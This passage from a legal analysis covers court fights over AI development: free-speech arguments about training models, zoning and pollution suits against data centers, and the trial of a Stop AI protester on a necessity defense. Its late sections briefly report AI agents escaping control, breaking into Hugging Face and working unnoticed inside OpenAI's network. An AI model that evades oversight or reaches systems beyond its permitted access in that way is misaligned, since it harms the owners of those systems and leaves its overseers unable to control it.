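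The decision has limited value as a precedent, since the Ninth Circuit withdrew it. Fletcher also wrote that she was not deciding whether all software is expressive. Her reasoning fits the training code that engineers write and read, but it fits a model's weights less well, because no person wrote those billions of numbers or can read them as an explanation of an idea.

A developer has a better free-speech argument when the government restricts what a model produces. Claude and ChatGPT produce text, and people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. The developer also decides which answers its model should give or refuse, much as an editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies can express themselves by selecting and arranging other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but wondered whether the same protection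 applies when a company leaves those choices to an AI.

If developing a model is speech, an order against it may be a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it happens. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so a plaintiff who wants to freeze AI development would then face a much heavier burden than the ordinary test for an injunction imposes. In the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War although the government said publication would damage national security.

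### The hydrogen bomb article

A judge once blocked a publication because he feared a catastrophe. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons and authorizes injunctions to keep it secret.

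In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction stopping a magazine from publishing an article. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. Like Posner in the stapler case a few years later, he compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly letting it publish might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

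Warren's reasoning appeals to people who fear AI because he did not require proof that nuclear war was likely. But he had a statute that covered the information and authorized the injunction, and nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs could kill millions of people. No comparable federal statute forbids training a frontier model, and experts disagree about how dangerous the next one will be.

The injunction also failed to keep the information secret. That September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of it. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article.

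### Training a model as conduct

The government, or a nonprofit seeking a freeze, can reply that training and running a model are conduct rather than speech, and that the state may regulate conduct. During a training run, computers adjust numbers, and the company isn't communicating with anyone. An agent that breaks into another company's network isn't expressing an opinion either, even though it writes code to do it.

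Courts have allowed orders that restrict speech when the orders target something other than the ideas expressed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but it upheld an injunction against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. Such an order must serve a substantial public interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent this, because the prostitution had nothing to do with selling books.

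*Arcara* could help the nonprofits and attorneys general who are suing under nuisance law. If they ask a judge to stop unsafe tests because agents escape and attack other people's computers, their reason is unrelated to what a model says. A limit on the computing power used in training wouldn't depend on that either. But if they want to stop a model because it spreads misinformation or gives teenagers bad advice, they are objecting to its words, which makes the company's free-speech argument much stronger.

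The conduct argument is also weaker when the order is a complete freeze. Even if a judge treats training as conduct, she may consider how much lawful expression depends on it, since people use new models to write, translate and do research. Under *Corley*, the plaintiffs would have to explain why a narrower order, such as one requiring secure testing, would not be enough.

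## Residents and local governments that block data centers

Companies train and run frontier models in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. An AI company can argue that its model is speech, but it can hardly argue that about the gas turbines that power some data centers. A developer usually needs the local government to zone the land, and may need permits for anything that pollutes the air or water. These laws impose exact duties, such as requiring a county to advertise a hearing a set number of days in advance. Neighbors can also easily show an injury of their own, because they will hear the fans and breathe the exhaust.

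If a judge rules that a data center's zoning approval was invalid, the old zoning applies again and the developer can't build. Neighbors need a preliminary injunction, which requires proof of likely harm and a bond, only if construction would otherwise start before the judge decides.

### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site in northern Virginia. It would have been the largest data center campus in the world, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal* (2026). In December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing, Prince William County's supervisors approved three rezonings of farmland 4 to 3, with one abstention. The county's planning commission and its staff had both recommended rejecting them.

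The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners sued the county and the developers. The American Battlefield Trust (a preservation society) and other opponents brought a similar case. Both groups argued that the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

Virginia law required two newspaper advertisements at least six days apart, and a county ordinance required at least five days between the second and the hearing. The county's clerk asked The Washington Post to run the first on November 28, but she did not answer an email telling her to confirm the order, and the newspaper never printed the advertisement. The county then bought three more, for December 2, 5 and 9. The first two ran only three days apart, and the last ran three days before the December 12 hearing. The county also did not let the public see the proposed ordinances until December 7.

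The Prince William County attorney warned supervisors of a "significant risk" of a legal challenge, according to Potomac Local News' *Judge Weighs Pause on Prince William Digital Gateway Ruling* (2025). One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing until the county had advertised it correctly, but the board rejected the motion 5 to 3.

Judge Kimberly Irving voided all three rezonings in August 2025, after a five-day trial. Judge Stuart Raphael of the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld her decision on March 31, 2026, in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*. The developers had objected that most of the plaintiffs knew about the hearing and some had spoken at it. Raphael replied that the advertising rule protects the whole public, so a plaintiff with standing can enforce it even if she attended the hearing. He admitted that a county could lose months of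 planning because it missed a deadline by one day, but said legislators had chosen an exact rule over a reasonable one. He took no side in the debate over data centers.

Standing was much easier for the neighbors to prove than it was for Tamlyn Hunt in Hawaii. Virginia requires a neighbor to live close to the site and to face a harm that differs from the general public's, but the harm need not have happened yet. One plaintiff lived 130 feet from the largest site and worried about the noise because his wife taught their six children at home. Another kept 25 beehives, and a third raised polo horses that loud sounds might frighten. These harms were predictions, as Hunt's were, but data centers are known to make noise.

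Raphael was strict in one respect, holding that living near one rezoned site did not entitle a plaintiff to challenge the other two rezonings. The residents therefore needed at least one plaintiff living near each site. For the southern site they had only one, a woman who lived 986 feet away.

The appeals court barred construction while the appeals continued. The county and one developer, Compass Datacenters, gave up in April 2026. On July 2 the other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and canceled the project, as Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reported.

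Prince William County could have advertised a new hearing and voted again, much as NIH redid its review of the frost bacteria. But by then the board had a new chair, Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project, and the developers would have had to start over with her. The missed advertisement delayed the project long enough for the county's politics to change, which the residents could not have counted on. They had lost an earlier suit against the 2022 amendment to the county's plan that first opened the area to data centers. That amendment is still in place, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

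### Saline Township and the cost of refusing

The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center for OpenAI and the software company Oracle on 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents. The township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land. Two days later, on September 12, 2025, the landowners and an affiliate of Related Digital sued the township.

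They accused the township of "exclusionary zoning". Michigan law bars local governments from completely excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable site exists. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that the township had a zoning category that would allow a data center but had not assigned any land to it. The township could have argued that the area did not need a data center serving customers all over the world. No judge considered the question, because the board agreed to settle within three weeks.

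Money was a large part of the reason. Saline Township's insurance for zoning disputes covered at most $500,000, including legal fees, and a trustee said that losing in court would have meant raising taxes, according to The Sun Times News. Mountain Media News' *Va. Court of Appeals stops major data center development* reported that Prince William County had approved $1.6 million for its Digital Gateway litigation by April 2026. The same amount would be about $700 for every resident of Saline Township. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, also told residents that winning would not prevent someone from building a data center on the same land later.

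The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. It let the project go ahead and provided $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for fire services in the area, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The company also promised to repair neighbors' wells if its operations dried them up. The township might have got none of these benefits if it had fought and lost. Lucas said nobody should read the vote as support for the data center.

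The settlement also left residents with few ways to object. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, asked to join the closed case and argued that the board had approved the deal in secret. Judge Julia Owdziej refused on February 20, 2026, when builders had already been at work for weeks. She found that the board had voted in public and that Haushalter had missed a 30-day deadline (Meerschaert, 2026, *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*).

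In January the board voted to rezone the land after all. Residents also hoped for a referendum, since Michigan voters can petition to put a rezoning on the ballot, but the board then rescinded the rezoning, which left nothing to vote on. Construction continued because the consent judgment overrode the township's zoning, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Reverses Decision to Rezone Land for Data Center*.

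The data center, now a $43 billion project, was still under construction in November 2026. The board reaffirmed a tax break for Oracle that month, after Haushalter's new lawyer questioned whether the township had held a required hearing in 2025. The break still needed approval from the state's tax commission.

Other developers have sued local governments since. In August 2026, two companies sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in federal court, claiming that its one-year moratorium had unlawfully halted their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). In *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, published on December 4, Key (2026) reported two more suits, both against the Virginia county. A small town that watches these cases may approve a project it dislikes to avoid being sued. Anti-SLAPP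 laws can protect a resident whom a developer sues for speaking at a hearing, but they do little for a town sued over its vote.

### Arrests at public meetings

Police have arrested some opponents of data centers. In December 2025, officers arrested three people at a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where residents were fighting a data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In February 2026, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested a farmer for trespassing after he spoke past his three-minute limit at a meeting about a proposed data center. It is unclear how these cases ended.

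A council can generally limit how long people speak, as long as it applies the limit regardless of their opinion, and can have someone removed for refusing to stop. Trespassing is harder to prove when the meeting is open to the public, because prosecutors must show that the speaker had lost permission to be there and stayed anyway.

### xAI's gas turbines

The dispute over xAI's data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, is about equipment that is already running. At its first site, xAI generated electricity with as many as 35 gas turbines, which the NAACP said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP and another group appealed the local health department's decision to grant those permits.

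xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary".

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, in federal court on April 14, 2026. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, usually after giving 60 days' notice. The plaintiffs said 27 turbines, half a mile from the nearest homes, could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The number of turbines has since grown to 69. The plaintiffs want the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose daily penalties. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, pointing out that each "mobile" turbine weighed 200,000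 pounds and was more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it. It argued that the military relied on xAI's chatbot, Grok, and that cutting off the power would threaten national security. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not dismiss a lawsuit that citizens had brought. She wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns "relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air plan.

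Neither ruling shut down any turbines. Brown had not ruled on the preliminary injunction by the end of October (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). On November 30 the government was asking her for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The state agency, which has let some turbines run for five months beyond the usual twelve, says her reading of the law does not bind it because it is not a party to the suit.

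The NAACP has a strong legal claim after the October 30 ruling, and its members' injuries are ordinary and understood by doctors. But the Justice Department's argument will matter more when Brown considers the injunction, because *Winter* requires her to weigh the hardships and the public interest. The Navy won that case on those factors.

An injunction might also come too late to achieve much. xAI says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. A permanent plant, which already has a permit for 41 turbines, will replace them. If the NAACP wins, xAI may have to run on less power for some months and then continue with cleaner equipment.

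Southaven residents have filed a separate suit for public nuisance and negligence. In August they complained that xAI wanted to talk about jobs, national security and the benefits of AI, all of which they called "a sideshow", according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026).

Mississippi's regulators have been tougher about water. They found that MZX Tech had started construction on about 30 acres without the permits that control polluted runoff, and said the company would face the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reported that the company told investors the penalties might total $6.1 million. That is about 0.03 percent of the $20 billion it plans to spend in Southaven.

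### Building somewhere else

These cases offer limited lessons to people who fear AI itself, because the claims concern land, noise, water and air. Even a judge convinced that the next AI model would be catastrophic could not void a rezoning for that reason. A developer who advertises every hearing on time and filters the exhaust has complied with these laws, regardless of what the computers are used for.

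An order also covers only one site. *Neighbors, preservationists cheer defeat of data center project* (Pope, 2026) reports that opponents in Prince William County were organizing against another proposal when QTS gave up. A company that loses one location can look for a county that wants the tax revenue, or rent space in an existing building.

Enough local refusals could still slow the industry, since AI companies need a lot of computing power and each lost site delays them. Mac Haddow, the president of the Oak Valley association, thinks developers can no longer build wherever they like. But a shortage of data centers would not necessarily slow the most dangerous work. A company with too few computers has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, and it might choose training.

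## The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn for blockading OpenAI

Residents can sometimes stop a data center by enforcing zoning and pollution laws. Wynd Kaufmyn objected to the AI that OpenAI was developing, but no law prohibited the company from developing it. On February 22, 2025, she and other members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Her defense at trial was that she had acted to prevent a catastrophe. A jury convicted her in June 2026. She went to jail in August, and several news outlets believe she was the first person jailed for protesting AI development.

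### From the chained door to jail

Kaufmyn had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* describes the blockade. The protesters padlocked the chain and sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called 911. Police officers told them that they were on private property but could continue the protest on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, and the officers gave them citations. February 22 was a Saturday, so the blockade probably kept out fewer employees than it would have on a weekday.

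Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors under the California Penal Code:

- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse at a riot (section 409)

The last charge is less serious than it sounds because Section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave, and the District Attorney's account of the blockade describes no violence.

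The case took more than a year to reach trial. In November 2025, three protesters still faced charges over the blockade, and the court postponed their trial to December 5, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025).

That month, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office walked onstage during an appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena to testify, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The office said its investigators had already tried to deliver it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, Futurism reported. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

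The defense needed Altman in person even though he had already said in public that the worst outcome of AI development was "lights out for all of us". Kaufmyn's lawyer could use his public statements to show why she was afraid. But OpenAI was not a party to the criminal case, so the statements were hearsay if her lawyer offered them to prove that the danger was real, and she needed a witness for that.

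Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who also testified for Elon Musk that spring, told Kaufmyn's jury that the development of increasingly capable AI should be subject to rigorous safety guarantees, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*. The judge in Musk's case had limited Russell's testimony to "the risks I've found credible", which did not include extinction, NTD reported. It is unclear whether Kaufmyn's judge, Michael Begert, set a similar limit.

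The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. She said Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different result, and that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans". District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end", according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*.

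Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. The court sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve about seven because each day in custody counted as two, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her jail term on August 14.

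In 2025, Kaufmyn turned down a police offer to let her protest lawfully on a sidewalk a few feet from where she sat. The sidewalk is so close that the stay-away order now forbids that protest too. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said they would challenge the order at the next court date.

Mishaan also said that Begert had dismissed the business-interference charge after the verdict "because of first amendment issues". If so, three convictions remain. Mishaan is the only source for the dismissal. The District Attorney's list of four convictions predates the sentencing, and Democracy Now! still listed business interference among the offenses when Kaufmyn was in jail. Her account is plausible, because section 602.1 does not apply to people engaged in constitutionally protected activity on the premises. But the First Amendment does not generally protect chaining someone else's door, and the trespassing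 conviction covers much the same conduct. News reports through August mention no appeal.

### Whether the jurors considered necessity

Jurors can rule on a necessity defense only if the judge allows it. When the trial opened, Judge Begert had not decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if he did and less if he did not.

Judge Begert probably allowed the necessity defense, because otherwise the prosecutor could have asked him to exclude Russell's testimony as irrelevant. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said the jury "rejected" the defense, according to NDTV, and IBTimes UK gave the same account. However, neither outlet quoted Begert's instructions to the jury, and the District Attorney's press release did not mention necessity. People also sometimes say a jury rejected an argument when the judge had kept the jury from considering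 it.

The test appears in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction that judges in the state read to jurors. The defendant must prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else
2. she had no adequate legal alternative
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided
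4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the threatened harm
5. a reasonable person would also have believed this under the circumstances
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency

Kaufmyn had to prove all six elements, but her burden of proof was lighter than the prosecution's because she only had to show that each was more likely true than not.

A judge must give an instruction on necessity if the defendant asks for it and supports it with substantial evidence, meaning evidence that would be enough for a reasonable jury that believed it. Such an instruction would therefore show that Begert thought a reasonable jury could acquit her, but not that he would have acquitted her himself. The verdict does not show which element of the defense was missing, and jurors may have had different doubts.

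Kaufmyn had little trouble with the sixth element, because she had not helped to build the AI she feared. The fourth was harder to meet. Nobody seems to have doubted that she feared AI, and she had been to jail before over nuclear weapons and foreign wars, but she also had to believe that blocking the door was necessary to prevent the harm. Before the trial she said she was "just focused on getting the message out", and before going to jail she said she wanted to sound the alarm. A prosecutor could argue that she wanted attention and did not expect the chain to prevent anything. She could answer that publicity was the way to prevent the harm.

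On the third element, the prosecution could point out that a chained door is dangerous in a fire. The defense would reply that this danger is trivial compared with human extinction, and that the protesters were sitting beside the chain. That reply works only if the blockade reduced the danger of extinction, because otherwise even a small fire risk would be greater than the danger it avoided.

### Imminence

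The instruction requires an "emergency", and according to its notes the threatened harm must be in the immediate future. Kaufmyn's best argument is that an emergency depends on when people have to act, which may be well before the harm occurs. Courts have excused sailors for mutinying when they thought their ship was unseaworthy, without requiring them to wait until it sank. If OpenAI is going to build a system that nobody can control, people have to stop the company before the system exists. Since no one knows when that will be, she could say that any day might be the last chance.

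The instruction also sets no minimum probability for the disaster. A gas leak with a 10 percent chance of blowing up a house is an emergency, and most people would forgive a neighbor who broke a window to turn off the gas. By analogy, a modest chance of extinction might be enough.

Unlike the neighbor, who knows which house is leaking, Kaufmyn could not name a model that OpenAI was about to finish in February 2025 and that was likely to escape human control. When the jurors heard the case, sixteen months after the blockade, the catastrophe had not happened. This does not prove that the risk was imaginary, but it does suggest that there had been time to try something else. If any day could be the last chance, the emergency has no end, and the defense would excuse daily blockades for years.

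Krueger told supporters outside City Hall that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". A gun to the head is plainly an imminent threat, but Kaufmyn had to prove that AI was one too.

Kaufmyn might have done better to rely on harms that had already begun. From jail she told Democracy Now! that AI was causing surveillance, job losses, suicides and mass shootings. People can believe that a chatbot can hurt a suicidal person today without predicting what future models will do. But blocking an office door does not turn off a chatbot, and people harmed by a product can sue its maker.

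### Legal alternatives

The police had told Kaufmyn she could protest lawfully on the sidewalk a few feet away. The sidewalk was as good a place as the doorway to tell passersby and employees about the danger, but it was useless for keeping employees out of the building. The offer therefore hurt her defense most if jurors thought the blockade was a way of getting attention.

She could also have lobbied legislators or supported a lawsuit. The defense can answer that people had tried both without success. Governor Newsom had vetoed California's main AI safety bill five months before the blockade, and a federal judge had dismissed a sprawling complaint against OpenAI the previous spring. The instruction refers to an *adequate* alternative, and one with no realistic chance of preventing the harm is arguably not adequate. A California appeals court considered a defendant's actual options in a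 1998 case, holding that a homeless man who had slept in a public park was entitled to the necessity instruction because he could not afford a lawful place to sleep.

Still, Kaufmyn had many more options than that man. Stop AI was less than a year into its campaign of blockades, and one vetoed bill does not show that politics has failed. After her sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Her remark supports the argument that she had a legal alternative.

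*Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a suit to freeze AI capabilities at current levels. The suit came 21 months after the blockade and may fail, but its legal basis, the state's Unfair Competition Law, was available in February 2025. Kaufmyn could reply that a retired teacher cannot bring a lawsuit of that size.

### Whether a blockade could have prevented the harm

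California's instruction has no separate requirement that the act be likely to work, but several of its elements imply one. A person must act "to prevent" the harm, and a reasonable person must think the act "necessary" to prevent it, which is hard to say of an act that could not have made a difference.

OpenAI trains its models in data centers far from its headquarters, and its engineers can work from home. The blockade ended when someone cut the chain, but even if it had lasted all week, other companies would have kept developing AI. In a discussion of Stop AI's plans, critics also noted that an acquittal would not have protected later blockades, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent and the police could still have removed protesters.

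Someone might still defend the blockade on expected-value grounds. Suppose it lowered the chance of human extinction by only one in a billion, perhaps by persuading a few people to support regulation. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, while the harm was an inconvenient Saturday. Courts describe necessity as a utilitarian defense, so this kind of argument is relevant to it.

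Nobody can tell whether the blockade lowered the risk by one in a billion, left it unchanged or raised it. A blockade may turn the public against the protesters' cause, or delay a company that is more careful than its rivals. The same arithmetic would justify much worse crimes, since burning down the building might lower the risk by more. Jurors had to decide whether Kaufmyn's act was *necessary* to prevent the harm, and a tiny expected benefit is far from enough to show that.

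### *Schoon* and indirect protest

Federal judges in California would probably not have let a jury hear the necessity defense. On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They splashed fake blood on the walls and carpet and ignored orders to leave. Three of them argued that they had acted to prevent bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were humanitarian but refused to consider a necessity defense.

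In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), Judge Robert Boochever of the Ninth Circuit agreed, and ruled more broadly than he needed to. He held that the necessity defense is never available for "indirect civil disobedience", when he could have held only that these protesters lacked evidence. He defined the term as breaking a law, or interfering with a government policy, that is not itself the target of the protest. The tax protesters, for example, did not object to the trespassing rules of the Tucson office. Black customers who sat at segregated lunch counters were protesting directly, because they broke the rule they opposed. Boochever also counted it as direct to physically stop a law from doing a specific harm, such as by blocking the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city has ordered added to its drinking water.

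He gave three reasons for excluding indirect protests:

- A policy that elected officials have lawfully adopted does not count as a harm, and its wider effects are too general.
- The crime cannot prevent the harm by itself, because someone else, such as Congress, must first change its mind.
- There is always a legal alternative, because people can petition Congress, even if they are unlikely to succeed.

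He did not rely on imminence, since he thought that an indirect protest might concern an imminent harm.

The decision does not bind California's courts, and its reasoning fits Kaufmyn's case imperfectly. His first reason mostly does not apply, because she was protesting against a private company and no legislature had voted for OpenAI to build superintelligence. If OpenAI's work is like the carcinogen, sitting in the company's doorway looks more like blocking the delivery than like throwing fake blood in a tax office, and the defense could say that Kaufmyn acted directly against the source of the danger.

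Boochever's second reason is much harder for Kaufmyn to answer. People who block a truck carrying poison keep it out of the water for as long as they stand there. Kaufmyn's blockade did not interrupt any training run, so although the danger came from the company itself, the protest could reduce it only indirectly, if OpenAI, legislators or the public responded.

The third reason applies to her as well, since Congress or the California legislature could regulate OpenAI. But Boochever took it too far, because if a petition is an adequate alternative no matter how unlikely it is to succeed, the word "adequate" adds nothing. He wrote that a prisoner in a burning jail need not wait in his cell because someone might conceivably save him. Protesters who expect a disaster before Congress acts may see their choice in much the same way. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez, who agreed with the result, would not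 say that the defense could never apply to an indirect protest, although he thought it would probably always fail.

Federal trial judges remain strict about the necessity defense. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* lets a defendant put the defense to the jury only if her evidence, viewed as favorably as possible, establishes every element. The court clarified in 2025 that her beliefs that the harm was imminent, that her act would help prevent it and that she had no legal alternative must all be reasonable as well as sincere.

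California has its own exclusion, developed by courts in cases about obstructing abortion clinics, which denies the necessity defense to anyone who interferes with another person's constitutional rights. AI companies already argue that some of their work is protected speech. If judges agree, prosecutors could try to use the exclusion to prevent juries from considering necessity in later blockade cases.

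### The climate trials

Climate activists have tried the necessity defense many times. Their victories sometimes encourage people who fear AI, but were won on narrower grounds than the headlines suggest.

The most favorable ruling came in Boston in March 2018. Thirteen people had blocked construction of a gas pipeline in the West Roxbury neighborhood, which the company had finished by the time of the ruling. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, equivalent to traffic tickets, so there was no jury. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let the defendants explain themselves, then ruled from the bench that they were not responsible by reason of necessity. Because she was a trial judge, her decision set no binding precedent.

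The "valve turners" took a greater risk. On October 11, 2016, five activists closed emergency valves in Washington, Montana, North Dakota and Minnesota, shutting down five pipelines that carried oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States, and then waited for the police. *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists* (Stephenson, 2018) reports that they had written to President Obama that no plausible legal means remained. Closing a valve has a more direct effect than chaining an office door because it stops the oil, if only for a few hours.

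In Minnesota, prosecutors brought felony charges against four people, according to the law review article *Civil Disobedience*. One of them, Annette Klapstein, called civil disobedience "the only thing we have left as ordinary citizens" when the political system does not respond. The trial judge, Robert Tiffany, allowed the defendants to argue necessity, and prosecutors failed to get an appeals court to stop him. Three defendants went to trial in October 2018. Tiffany acquitted them when the prosecution rested because it had not proved that they damaged the pipeline, so their climate experts never testified and the jury never considered necessity.

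In Washington, Ken Ward's first trial ended with a hung jury, and a second jury convicted him of burglary in 2017. The judge had not allowed a necessity defense at either trial. In 2019 the state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, holding that excluding the defense had violated Ward's constitutional right to present one. Ward had offered evidence that his decades of lawful campaigning had not worked. Washington law also required him to show only that he reasonably thought his act necessary to "avoid or minimize" a harm, so he did not need to claim that closing one valve would end climate change. The court did not decide whether he was justified, only that a jury should have been able to consider it.

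Judges in Montana and North Dakota refused to allow the defense, and juries there convicted the activists. Michael Foster, the North Dakota defendant, received a three-year sentence with two years suspended, compared with one week for Kaufmyn.

Ward's appeal is the most useful of these cases for a defendant like Kaufmyn, because the court rejected *Schoon*'s view that lawful politics is always an adequate alternative. But the ruling helps a defendant get the necessity defense before a jury, which Kaufmyn apparently managed without it. None of these climate defendants won by persuading a jury of necessity. California's jury instruction also refers to an act necessary "to prevent" the harm, which is harder to satisfy than Washington's "minimize".

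### The defense after the incidents of 2026

Kaufmyn went to jail a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and said she was beginning to feel vindicated. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of AI, told Democracy Now! that a swarm of agents had collaborated for months inside OpenAI's network without any human noticing. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of a "real risk" that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from its own models' misbehavior from "very low" to "low". Leahy dismissed such ratings as marketing, but a defense lawyer might still cite the increase to a jury.

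These events would help her little on appeal, or even at a retrial, because the fourth and fifth elements concern what she believed in February 2025 and whether that belief was reasonable then. She could use the break-in to argue that the danger had been real all along, but not to explain a decision she made 17 months earlier.

Someone who blockaded an AI company today would have a stronger case that the danger was real. She could point to agents that had escaped and to Altman's own warning to the UN Security Council. A reasonable person could take the danger seriously without relying on Russell or any other outside expert. Imminence would still be difficult to prove, because the break-in did limited damage and nobody died. It shows that companies lose control of their agents, but it doesn't show that the next loss of control will kill people soon.

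The same events have made it harder to argue there is no legal alternative. By December 2026, ten states and several nonprofits had asked courts to restrict OpenAI, which had itself paused the training of its most capable models. A prosecutor could ask why the defendant had to chain a door while judges were considering orders that would do far more. She could answer that none of those judges had yet ordered a halt to training, and that OpenAI could end its pause at any time. That answer would be strongest if the company had announced it was resuming training and a court had just refused to intervene.

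She would also have to explain what the blockade could achieve. Blocking the entrance would not stop an escaped agent, but it could keep out the employees who have to shut it down. If that happened during an incident like the one in July, the prosecution could argue that the protest had made the danger worse.

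## Stay-away orders, warrants and heavier charges against protesters

Police cited Wynd Kaufmyn for the blockade of OpenAI, and she went to jail only after a jury convicted her. A judge can jail an arrested protester much sooner, while his case is still pending, if he disobeys a stay-away order by returning to the same building.

### Guido Reichstadter's return to OpenAI

Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, put a chain through OpenAI's door handles on February 22, 2025. A judge later barred him from the company's premises. On December 3 he announced on X that he would continue protesting at OpenAI, and the next day police arrested him outside its headquarters. KQED reported that he was in county jail without bond on December 5.

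Violating such an order is a misdemeanor in California, with a maximum of six months in jail. It is easier to prove than interfering with a business. The prosecutor has to show that the defendant knew about the order and willfully disobeyed it, and Reichstadter had announced his plans in public. The prosecutor would not have to show that he blocked anything. California lets a defendant argue at trial that the order was unconstitutional, but a judge would probably uphold an order keeping someone away from a building after he had chained its door.

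It is unclear what happened to his case. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reported that in February 2026 he was still awaiting trial over the blockade. When Kaufmyn's trial opened that June, he was free and spoke at her press conference. Gazetteer SF described her as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had decided his case by then. Prosecutors may have dropped the charges, made a deal with him or kept the case open.

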